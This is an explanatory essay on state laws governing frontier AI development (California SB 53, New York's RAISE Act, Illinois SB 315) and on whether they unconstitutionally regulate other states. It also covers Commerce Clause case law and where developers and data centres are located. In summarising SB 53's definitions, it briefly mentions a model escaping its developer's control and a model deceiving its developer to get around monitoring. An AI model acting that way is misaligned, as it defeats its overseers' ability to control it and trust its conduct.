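# State Regulation of Frontier AI Development and Its Effects on Other States

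## The state laws and the constitutional rules they must meet

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as the large language models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Congress has not passed a statute on how companies must build them, but California passed one in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. Each law imposes duties on the companies that train the models. Most of these companies have their headquarters in California, and they generally sell the same model in every state.

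When a California law leads a company to change how it tests and releases a model, the change also affects people in Ohio, who did not elect California's legislators. Whether this is unfair to Ohio and whether it is unlawful are separate questions, because a state can have a reasonable grievance about another state's statute but no constitutional claim against it.

### Developers and deployers

According to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, California's law differed from other AI bills by regulating the "developers" who build the underlying model. Many bills regulate "deployers", the businesses that use an AI tool, for example with their customers.

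Suppose a hospital in Cleveland, the deployer, uses a language model to draft discharge notes. An Ohio rule on how hospitals may use such tools mostly affects hospitals in Ohio. But a state rule on how the developer trains, tests, documents or releases the model affects customers across the country, because the developer does those things once and supplies the same model to all of them.

The term "deploy" is slightly confusing in all three statutes because it means making a model available to a third party, which the developer does.

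### What the three laws require

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) came first, and the other two states copied much of it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including those used in later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

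The law concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion in property. The model must have provided expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as lost property.

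SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics. These include how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it manages the risk from models it uses only in-house.

Under SB 53, the company writes its own standard, and California's attorney general can sue if the company breaks it. The law sets no maximum level of risk, requires no licence, and gives no official the power to block a release. The company can also change the standard, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer therefore decides much of its own legal burden, and a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise less. The legislature acknowledged in the statute's findings that the major developers had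 already been publishing such standards voluntarily, though not all of them consistently. The law therefore changes less in Ohio than "California regulates AI" suggests, because it largely makes voluntary promises enforceable.

Some duties go beyond the companies' earlier practice, or at least make it mandatory. Frontier developers of any size must publish a short report when they release a new model, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and of the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also send the state summaries of the risk from in-house use, normally every three months, so the law covers even models that have never been sold. All frontier developers must report any "critical safety incident". The term covers deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights or the developer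 loses control of a model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on December 19, 2025, and then signed a negotiated amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed the original text and replaced it. The 2025 bill would have barred a developer from releasing a model that it judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The amended law doesn't include that ban, so summaries of the RAISE Act from 2025 can mislead.

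The current version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows SB 53 almost clause by clause and covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in New York. It adds a registration requirement, under which a large developer must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, name its significant owners and pay a share of the office's costs. Without a current statement, the developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The office can also write further reporting rules, so New York could add requirements without a new vote in the legislature. Accredited colleges and universities in New York are exempt when they do academic research on AI.

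Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. The act goes beyond the other two state laws by requiring an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

Beginning in 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an outside auditor with expertise in frontier-model safety. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, although the developer can require on-site review and forbid copying. The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material departures and assesses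 its internal controls. Within 30 days, the company must post a summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website, where people in other states can also read it. Qualified auditors may be hard to find. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins warned clients that financial auditors may lack AI expertise and AI safety researchers may lack formal audit experience.

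Latham & Watkins also charted the three laws side by side. Along the same lines, with the statutes' own details filled in:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (as amended) | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties January 1, 2028 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 training operations | Same | Same |
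| Large frontier developer | More than $500 million annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Large developers publish and follow one | Same | Same |
| Report at release | All frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Risk from in-house use | Large developers send summaries, normally every three months | Same | Same |
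| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report within 24 hours | Same | Same |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Registration | None | Every two years, plus a share of costs | Every year, plus a share of costs |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |

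The states' incident-reporting deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length. California allows 15 days from the discovery of an incident. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, which can start earlier, once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has happened. A company subject to all three laws will probably build its procedures around the shorter deadline, in which case New York and Illinois law will determine how quickly firms in San Francisco report incidents.

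The main penalties in all three states apply only to large developers, and they are modest for companies of that size. One million dollars is 0.2 percent of the minimum revenue for a "large" developer. However, each violation counts separately, and a public suit by an attorney general harms a company more than the fine does.

The states also left room for federal law to take over. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (displaces) it. California and New York can each allow a developer to meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard. Illinois would let developers satisfy its whole Act by following a qualifying federal standard, but only if that standard also required independent audits.

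The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) called the result "essentially a national framework". That description is fair for the core definitions and publication duties, since a developer covered by one of the laws will almost certainly be covered by the others. It fits audits and registration less well.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier written SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have set up a regulatory framework to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after heavy lobbying. He then convened a working group on frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). SB 53 carries out that group's recommendations, and California legislative analysts described it as "much narrower than its predecessor".

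### Effects, control and favouritism

Objections to these laws on behalf of other states come in three versions, and the differences between them decide most of the legal argument.

The mildest claim is that the law has effects in other states, and it plainly does. If a developer delays a release to finish its risk assessments, customers in Ohio wait too, and if the assessments find a dangerous flaw, Ohio is safer. These effects can help or hurt, and almost any economic regulation by a large state will produce some. Newsom hoped for one form of spillover. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* noted that he called the law a blueprint for other states when he signed it.

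Claiming that a state law governs conduct in other states goes further than claiming that it influences a national market. For example, a company might train a model in Texas, keep the weights there and employ nobody in California. If California's attorney general sued that company over how it guarded those weights, California would be regulating conduct in Texas. How close the three statutes come to this depends on their wording and on which companies the states pursue.

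The remaining claim is that the law favours in-state interests. Of the three claims, only this one alleges discrimination in the legal sense, which means treating in-state and out-of-state economic interests differently in a way that benefits the in-state side. California would have discriminated if it had demanded risk assessments only from developers with headquarters in other states, or had waived the duty for companies that rent computing power in California, because outside firms would then carry a burden that local firms escape. A California law does not discriminate against Ohio in this sense merely because it ignores what Ohioans want, though people might use the word that way in ordinary speech. The size of a law's effects on other states does not determine whether it discriminates.

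### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred from that power a limit on the states, called the dormant Commerce Clause, which applies even where Congress has done nothing. The limit has its roots in petty trade wars between the states. Justice Neil Gorsuch gave examples in an opinion abridged in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (Barnett and Blackman, 2023). Before the Constitution, Rhode Island put special taxes on New England rum from outside the state, and Connecticut charged duties on goods from other states.

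Challengers invoke three rules under this heading:

- **Discrimination.** A state may not protect local businesses by burdening their out-of-state competitors.
- **Extraterritoriality.** A state may not regulate conduct that takes place wholly outside its borders. How much of this rule belongs to the dormant Commerce Clause is in dispute.
- **Pike balancing.** Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can strike down even a neutral law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

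In *Pike*, Arizona ordered a grower to pack its Arizona cantaloupes inside the state before shipping them, which would have required the company to build a $200,000 packing plant it did not need. The Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional.

### National Pork Producers v. Ross

The leading modern case on state laws that affect other states concerns California's Proposition 12, which about 63 percent of participating voters approved in November 2018. It bans the sale in California of whole pork from a breeding pig, or from its immediate offspring, if the farmer kept the breeding pig in a space too small for it to lie down, stand up, stretch its limbs or turn around. The ban also covers pork from farms outside California.

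Most of the farms that supply California's pork are in other states. Californians eat 13 percent of the country's pork but raise hardly any pigs, according to the question that the challengers put before the Supreme Court in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2022). Two trade groups, the National Pork Producers Council and the American Farm Bureau Federation, sued on behalf of their members. They estimated that complying with California's standard would raise production costs by 9.2 percent at the farm, a little over $13 a pig, and that farmers would have to spend between $290 million and $348 million on new housing. They also argued that a farmer could not easily confine the cost to California. Processors sell parts of the same pig in many states, so the whole animal must meet California's standard even when most of the meat goes elsewhere. Critics of SB 53 make a similar complaint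 about AI models.

The district court dismissed the pork producers' case before trial, holding that their complaint, even with its facts taken as true, did not describe a constitutional violation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed, and the Supreme Court affirmed by five votes to four in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* on May 11, 2023. The decision therefore settles what a challenger has to allege. No court found that the producers were wrong about what Proposition 12 would cost them.

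The producers conceded that Proposition 12 imposes the same burdens on California pig farmers as on those in other states, which left the Court little to decide about discrimination. Gorsuch, writing for the Court, treated that concession as very damaging because he saw the ban on protectionism as lying at the "very core" of the dormant Commerce Clause.

All nine justices rejected the producers' extraterritoriality argument. The producers had proposed an "almost per se" rule that would invalidate nearly any state law with the practical effect of controlling commerce outside the state. They relied on older cases in which the Court had struck down New York and Connecticut laws on the prices of milk, liquor and beer. Gorsuch read those cases as being about protectionism, since each law tried to deprive out-of-state sellers or buyers of a price advantage. He also thought the proposed rule would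 endanger a great many ordinary laws, because virtually all state laws have "ripple effects" beyond the state's borders. Under the ruling, a state law is not invalid merely because it changes what companies do elsewhere, but Gorsuch pointed to other parts of the Constitution, including the Due Process Clause, that limit a state's territorial reach.

The *Pike* claim also failed, but the five justices in the majority disagreed about why, and about whether judges can weigh economic costs against moral benefits. A majority of the Court still accepted that a neutral law can be struck down under *Pike* if its burden on interstate commerce is severe enough. Gorsuch added that if the pork industry needed a single national rule, it could ask Congress for one, as it had already done without success.

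The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) concluded that the decision upholding Proposition 12 narrowed the doctrine, which clearly helps states that want to defend AI laws. But Proposition 12 set a condition on selling pork, an ordinary consumer good, in California, while much of SB 53 concerns documents, testing and in-house use, which take place before a sale or without one. A judge could find SB 53 easier to defend because publishing a framework is less burdensome than rebuilding a barn, or harder to defend because the requirement is harder to describe as a rule about what is sold in California.

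In a separate opinion joined by Justices Alito, Kavanaugh and Jackson, Chief Justice John Roberts agreed that no "almost per se" rule exists. But he thought the producers' *Pike* claim plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce, including harm to the national pork market beyond the farmers' own compliance costs. He would have vacated the Ninth Circuit's judgment and sent the case back for that court to decide whether the alleged burden outweighed Proposition 12's local benefits. One more vote would have given the producers another round of argument in the Ninth Circuit, with the law still in force. The Federalist Society summarises his position correctly, but commentators have sometimes overstated how close Proposition 12 came to falling. Courthouse News reported that the four justices in the minority thought the Court should have struck it down.

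## Where frontier models are built

Most of the leading US developers of frontier AI are based in the San Francisco Bay Area and sell to customers in every state. This is closer to the reverse of the situation under California's Proposition 12, where hardly any of the pig farmers who had to comply worked in California. However, the computers that train the developers' models are mostly in other states, such as Texas, Indiana and Tennessee.

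### The developers

The state laws set thresholds for training computation and revenue but name no companies, so outsiders have to infer which companies are covered. A news digest, Briefly's *Newsom signs bill specifically targeting a handful of Bay Area tech giants*, listed Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as above the revenue threshold. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) listed OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register in New York by January 1, 2027.

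*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists twelve developers that have published safety policies. METR's list adds Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, along with foreign companies such as Naver of South Korea. A company can publish a policy without having trained a model large enough to count. Microsoft and Amazon easily pass the revenue test and probably belong on the list below, but this is not certain.

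| Developer | Head office | Main research base | Large computing sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | San Francisco, California | San Francisco | Abilene, Texas; Atlanta, Georgia; Wisconsin |
| Anthropic | San Francisco, California | San Francisco | Indiana, Mississippi, Tennessee, New York |
| Google | Mountain View, California | Mountain View and London | Nebraska, Iowa, Ohio, Oklahoma |
| Meta | Menlo Park, California | Menlo Park | Ohio, Indiana, Texas |
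| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Starbase, Texas | Palo Alto, California, before the merger | Memphis, Tennessee |
| Microsoft | Redmond, Washington | Redmond, with staff in the Bay Area | Atlanta, Georgia; Wisconsin; Arizona |
| Amazon | Seattle, Washington | Seattle, with a San Francisco lab | Owns the Indiana and Mississippi sites that Anthropic uses |

The last column draws on Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images and building permits.

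By head office, California has four of the seven. SpaceX bought xAI, which makes the Grok models, in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Musk merges xAI and SpaceX to form $1.2T company* (2026). When SpaceX filed to sell shares to the public that June, its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave a Texas address for its principal offices. Grok's developer therefore has a Texas parent company, but the merger alone doesn't move any engineers out of Palo Alto. The merger also clearly makes xAI a "large" developer, because the laws count the revenue of affiliated companies.

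### California's share

In *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025), Governor Newsom's office credited California with 33 of the world's top 50 privately held AI companies. That count excludes publicly traded companies such as Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. A day later, the Office of the Governor of California (2025) gave the same number without the words "privately held". The law firm Mintz's *Charting the Future of AI Governance* used a similar count, 32 of the top 50, to argue that SB 53 would be especially powerful. The count is a fair guide to where AI businesses start, but the vast majority of start-ups fall below the laws' thresholds.

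The origin of the leading models is a closer measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), from the working group that Newsom convened, includes eight examples of noteworthy frontier models from March 2025. Three were Chinese. The other five came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, all of which then had their head offices in the Bay Area. The sample is small, and a list drawn up today might well include a model from Amazon or Microsoft.

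California looks much less dominant in AI employment. It had 15.7 percent of US job postings for AI work in 2024, against 8.8 percent for Texas and 5.8 percent for New York, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as cited by the Office of the Governor of California. California has about 12 percent of the country's people, so its lead per person is small. But this measure covers every employer that wants AI skills, including banks and hospitals, and researchers at frontier developers make up a tiny part of it, so it is weak evidence of who trains the largest models.

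Investment figures point the other way:

- Companies with head offices in California took 80 percent of the start-up funding that Crunchbase recorded for AI companies in 2025, the highest share it had seen, according to a Crunchbase News article that CryptoRank reposted.
- The Bay Area alone took 51 percent of US funding for AI start-ups between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and New York State 11 percent, according to the Office of the Governor of California. This count covers only companies on Carta, a platform that start-ups use to manage their shares.
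- In 2026 California had attracted $366 billion of venture capital by the time of a *Los Angeles Times* article that GovTech's *Billionaire Tax Threat Hasn’t Stifled Venture Capital Investment* (2026) republished. That covers all industries, though mostly AI, and New York came second with $27 billion.

The newspaper described the $366 billion as three times the total for all other states, which would be 75 percent of the national figure, but also as around 90 percent of it. Although either share is very large, OpenAI and Anthropic together raised half of the money, so the total depends heavily on where two companies have their head offices. Funding statistics also record a company's address, and AI companies spend much of their capital elsewhere.

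### Anthropic in five states

Epoch AI's database covers 99 large AI data centres around the world. Texas has 15 of them, Ohio and Virginia seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa four each. Many of the new sites are in the Midwest and South, close to major power infrastructure and fibre networks. In its timeline of the largest sites' growth, Epoch AI links no centre in California to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

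Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spreads its work across several states. It is a Delaware corporation with its principal offices in San Francisco, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its staff there can decide what to train and write the code, but the computation runs on chips in other states. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, which has roughly the computing power of 818,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit of comparison. Anthropic also uses two Amazon sites in Mississippi and shares the Lake Mariner site in New York State with G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates. In Memphis, it uses Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, which belong to SpaceX, a direct competitor.

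These arrangements cost far more than the head office. Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business over terms running into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Investment that funding statistics count as Californian therefore pays for chips in Indiana and Tennessee.

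Epoch AI doesn't record which site trained which Claude model, and a company can use the same chips for experiments, training or answering customers. Staff in San Francisco could plausibly plan a model, train it in Indiana, test it remotely and decide to release it. Data centres in several states could then run copies of it for customers.

SB 53's duties involve work in different places. Staff at the head office write the safety framework, the release report and the risk summaries, and decide whether a model is safe enough to release. But the framework also has to explain how the company protects unreleased model weights, and copies of the weights are wherever the chips are. If Anthropic trains a model in New Carlisle, Indiana, keeping the commitments it made under California's law depends partly on the locks, guards and network controls in a building that Amazon owns.

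Under New York's law, training a Claude model at Lake Mariner would probably count as developing it partly in the state, even if Anthropic had no customers there.

Texas has the most data centres on Epoch AI's list. Its AI statute, which took effect in January 2026, is mainly aimed at misuse and consumer protection, according to Mintz, and bans practices such as social scoring. California, where the most developers have their head offices, has regulated how companies develop AI.

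### What the concentration means for each side

Defenders of SB 53 point out that the main developers are in California. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the presence of so many leading companies gives the state "both the capability and responsibility" to help keep the technology safe. On this view, California is regulating businesses within its borders, as states normally do. The location of the data centres weakens this argument only a little, because most of SB 53's duties concern decisions and documents that head-office staff make.

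The Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group critical of California's AI laws, argued in *AFTF's Comment on State Laws Having Adverse Effects* (2025) that the state's market size and concentration of developers turn its statutes into national practice. It sent the comment to the Justice Department and the National Economic Council two weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. Its examples were a law on labelling AI-generated images, video and audio and a law requiring some bots to identify themselves. Companies could in principle follow such rules only for Californian users, but the group complained that most wouldn't take the trouble. The argument is stronger against a development rule, because a company trains a model only once for all its users.

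California also has leverage that other states lack because the developers have their head offices there. A company can avoid the rules of a state where it only has customers by giving up its sales there. To avoid its home state's rules, it has to move, and even that may not be enough. *AI Could Become the Next Victim of the 'Sacramento Effect'*, a Reason opinion piece about an earlier California bill, argued that in most cases companies can't simply move the development of large models out of a state to avoid its regulations.

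Still, a state can regulate companies that have their headquarters elsewhere. None of the seven developers has its headquarters in New York, yet the RAISE Act can cover them all, because the location of a developer's headquarters doesn't by itself decide coverage, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The statute requires a large developer to give the address of its principal place of business and, separately, of each office in New York (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*). If OpenAI moved to Austin, it would still have to register in New York for as long as it offered its models there.

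### Whether developers would leave

The property firm Partners Real Estate counted 192 corporate headquarters that had moved to Texas since 2018, more than 135 of them from California, according to ETV Bharat's *Texas Emerges As US' New Economic Powerhouse Amid California Exodus* (2026). The Bay Area had a net loss of 156 headquarters between 2018 and 2024, and no government agency keeps a full national tally, according to International Business Times' *Texas Dominates Corporate Relocations in 2026 as California Suffers Steep Headquarters Losses* (2026). Both figures cover all industries, and property firms earn money when companies move.

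Most of the reasons on record for these moves do not concern AI law. The Los Angeles Times' *Public Storage is the latest company to leave California for Texas* (2026) reported that Chevron announced its move after years of conflict with the state over climate and energy policy. Musk moved the headquarters of SpaceX and X in 2024 because of a state law on whether schools must tell parents about a pupil's change of gender identity. The one frontier developer that now has a Texas parent came under it through a merger, after the parent had moved because of the schools law. Palantir, a data-analysis company that uses AI heavily, moved from Palo Alto to Denver in 2020 and to the Miami area in 2026. Its chief executive attributed the first move to a clash with Silicon Valley's values.

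A company can also move its headquarters without moving most of its employees. Only about 600 of Palantir's 4,429 employees worked in the Denver office when it moved its headquarters, according to Fox Business' *AI giant Palantir moves its headquarters to Florida* (2026). Public Storage kept its California office after its move, and had already been hiring mostly in Texas for some years.

Seven months after SB 53 took effect, The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reported that Google was concentrating its AI leadership in Mountain View to compete better with the two companies. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the work on its Gemini models, had moved to California, and some staff in London were leaving, though Google said London remained an important hub. The move is good evidence that Google values being near its rivals, but weaker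 evidence about the effect of SB 53, because Google would have to obey the law wherever Kavukcuoglu worked.

Threats to leave deserve even less weight than recorded moves, because the people who make them usually want to stop a law and lose little if they stay after it passes. In the 2026 dispute over a proposed tax on Californian billionaires, the billionaires' homes moved more easily than the laboratories. Fox Business reported that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg were leaving for Florida because of the proposal. In the same year, Google's AI leaders were gathering in California, and GovTech's figures show investors putting record-sized sums into Californian companies.

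This does not prove that developers would stay in a state whatever rules it passed. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, moving a research laboratory takes time, and the law mostly makes companies keep promises they had already made. A law that blocked releases or imposed heavy liability would give them a much stronger reason to leave, and no state has yet enacted one.

Companies can place data centres more easily than researchers because they choose new sites all the time, and New York offers an early test of whether state regulation affects those choices. Epoch AI estimated that the state's Lake Mariner site had the computing power of about 110,000 H100s at the end of May 2026 and projected about 470,000 by the end of March 2027, three months after the RAISE Act takes effect. Epoch AI's timeline for the site begins in October 2024, well before New York's legislature passed the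 bill, so the expansion may only reflect earlier commitments.

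## The case that one state is governing the whole country

Because a developer sells the same model everywhere, some lawyers, investors and officials argue that a state that regulates how companies build frontier models in practice legislates for everyone else. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, has developed this argument most fully. He accepts that advanced AI poses real risks and wants states to police many uses of it, but he disputes a state's right to decide how a company builds a model that the whole country will use.

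Frazier also holds posts at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and the Abundance Institute. The Abundance Institute signed Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), which urged Congress to temporarily override certain state AI laws.

### One training run for fifty states

The argument starts with the cost of training. A frontier training run can last several months and cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Frazier reasoned in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority* that no company can afford a separate run for each state. A developer that changes its training to satisfy California will therefore supply the changed model to Ohio too.

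Frazier thinks this distinguishes AI from the pork in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. Frazier (2025) told a House subcommittee in September 2025 that "a pig is a pig", while a model trained under one state's rules will differ from a model trained under another's. In *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation*, Frazier (2025) added that farmers could raise some pigs for California and the rest as before. The pork producers had disputed this in court, but the difference is still large because farmers can at least house some pigs separately, while no developer can build a separate frontier model for each state.

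Small changes may also matter more in AI. In an article published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Frazier and R Street's Adam Thierer argued that a subtle change to training made for one state could affect the answers people receive everywhere. They compared training to baking, where swapping sugar for salt ruins the cookies.

The case that one state is governing the whole country is strong when a law dictates how a company trains its models. If California ordered developers to remove certain biology papers from their training data, researchers in Ohio would get a model that was less capable in biology, and Ohio could do nothing about it.

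None of the three enacted laws does anything like this. A developer can meet SB 53's publication and reporting duties with the model it was going to train anyway. The California Attorney General described the law to Congress as "transparency and reporting requirements". The duties in Frazier's own summary of New York's RAISE Act concern publication, state oversight and incident reports, which a company can meet in two states with one model, although he has argued that a developer can't train models that comply with both New York's mandates and California's expectations. Frazier and Thierer conceded that some AI rules may leave the national product unchanged, though they think it is hard to tell which.

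A transparency law can still affect the model indirectly, because SB 53 obliges large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a company has promised to hold back any model that gives expert help with biological weapons and releases one that does, California can sue it. People in Ohio might then wait longer or receive a model with more safeguards. But the company decides what to promise, so California affects Ohio much less than it would if the state chose the training data.

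### Equal states and absent voters

Frazier next argues from the equality of the states. Virginia had about a fifth of the population at the founding and supplied several national leaders, yet it had no more authority over national matters than Delaware. He thinks the same is true of California, whatever the size of its economy. The framers knew of large states that exploited their position, such as New York, which charged fees to ships passing through its waters.

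The Supreme Court decisions on equality that Frazier cites support this step less than he needs. Two of them limited Congress. *Coyle v. Smith* (1911) stopped it from dictating where Oklahoma put its capital, and *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013) concerned unequal treatment of states under the federal Voting Rights Act. *Kansas v. Colorado* (1907) was a dispute between states, over water that Colorado took from the Arkansas River before it reached Kansas. The Court called the states equals and accepted that Colorado had done Kansas some harm, but it dismissed the suit because the benefit to Colorado was much greater.

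States with equal authority can also have unequal influence. Delaware could pass SB 53 word for word, and it already has great influence over American business because a large share of big companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated there and follow its corporate law.

The argument from consent is more persuasive. People in Ohio cannot vote out a legislator in Sacramento. Frazier wrote that they would be "under the thumbs of state legislators over which they have no control", much as Americans were before the Constitution, when states imposed burdens on one another's residents.

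Judges have sometimes deferred to state safety laws partly because local businesses usually bear the burden and can complain to local politicians. This reasoning partly favours California's SB 53, since most of the companies it regulates have their head offices in the state and can lobby its legislature. Amazon and Microsoft, based in Washington State, have a weaker claim to be heard in Sacramento, and an ordinary user in Ohio has none. That user can vote for members of Congress, however, and Congress can pass a law that overrides California's.

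Taken alone, the arguments from equality and consent would condemn many laws besides those on AI. California's rules on pork, privacy and car emissions all change what people elsewhere buy. Car emissions are a poor comparison, because Congress wrote an exception for California into the Clean Air Act, so the rest of the country consented through its representatives. The privacy law is closer to the AI case. The Reason article on the "Sacramento effect" described how companies followed California's 2018 privacy law more widely because they found that easier than keeping track of different standards. The article applied the same reasoning to other laws, suggesting that some privacy statutes might also be open to constitutional challenge. That position is consistent, but it would put many ordinary state laws at risk.

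Frazier does not go that far. He acknowledges that California's emissions rules spread in the same way, but argues that AI is different because delaying it would deny people "the greatest driver of human flourishing we've yet to develop". How much is at stake doesn't settle which government should act. If AI can do that much good, it can probably also do a lot of harm, and states have an interest in both.

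His point about training gives him a better answer. A car maker can build two versions of a car, and a website can treat Californian customers differently, but a developer can't divide a training run by state. If his objection covers only rules that a company can't confine to one state, it doesn't apply to most consumer protection law. But he then has to show that a particular law changes the model or keeps it off the market, and the three current statutes mostly do neither.

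The objection would have been much stronger against the 2025 version of the RAISE Act, which included a ban on releasing dangerous models. A company would be very unlikely to tell New York that a model was too dangerous to release and then offer it in the other 49 states.

### Congress for development, states for use

Frazier therefore proposes that Congress govern the development of frontier models and that each state govern their use within its borders. A state could punish deceptive uses of AI, set standards for the AI its own agencies buy, or require a business to disclose when it uses AI in a particular setting. A school district could decide when teachers may use a chatbot, since that decision affects nobody outside the district.

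The hard part is defining the line. Frazier drafted a model federal bill that tries to do so:

- **"AI innovation"** covers research, training, preparing a model for wide distribution, and decisions about its release. Washington would control it, and for three years states could regulate it only with a waiver.
- **"AI use"** covers the application of a system to a particular activity in a state, such as hiring or policing. States would keep control of it.

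Under this division, states could regulate fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model for a narrower purpose, when a company does it for local needs. Frazier thus accepts that a company can adapt a model for one place without repeating the whole training run. The bill would also allow state requirements that have a trivial influence on a model's design, if their main effect is on use within the state.

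Even so, the draft would probably displace SB 53. It bars state laws on AI innovation that affect interstate commerce, including safety-testing requirements on advanced models, without requiring proof that the state law had changed a model. Frazier would therefore bar more state laws than his argument about training runs can justify. He still praised SB 53's regular review of definitions as a step in the right direction.

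People who doubt that state laws are causing chaos can still want Congress to regulate AI development. In September 2025, the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, found that the feared conflict between state rules had not materialised and that proposed state rules for developers were largely about transparency. It still thought the case for federal regulation was strongest for model development, because the industry is national and the federal government was building expertise that states lack. An essay from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) proposed a more gradual approach, in which Congress and the states would work out over several years who should regulate what.

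Frazier's division of authority determines who may regulate, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will. Congress could claim sole authority over AI development and then enact no rules for it.

### The obstruction doctrine

Congress would have to pass a statute to put Frazier's division into effect. In *The Obstruction Doctrine*, which the Cato Institute published in July 2026, Frazier argued that courts could strike down some state laws without waiting for Congress. He presented the doctrine as a name for what judges had been doing for over a century.

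Frazier's main source is *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925). Buck wanted to run a bus line between Seattle and Portland. Oregon agreed, but Washington State refused him a certificate because it thought the route already had enough transport. Justice Louis Brandeis, writing for the Supreme Court, held that the refusal was unconstitutional. Frazier draws three faults in the Washington law from Brandeis's opinion and turns each into a test.

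| A state may not | Fault in *Buck* | Later cases | Use in the AI debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close off access to a national market | Washington decided who could use the highway, rather than how they used it | *Great A&P Tea Co. v. Cottrell* (1976) | SB 1047, the vetoed California bill |
| Regulate a subject that needs one national rule | Washington judged whether there was enough interstate competition, a federal matter | *Southern Pacific Co. v. Arizona* (1945) | New York's RAISE Act |
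| Hinder an established federal initiative | Washington restricted a highway that Congress had helped to fund | *Raymond Motor Transportation v. Rice* (1978); *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981) | Frazier names the internet and the power grid as networks to protect |

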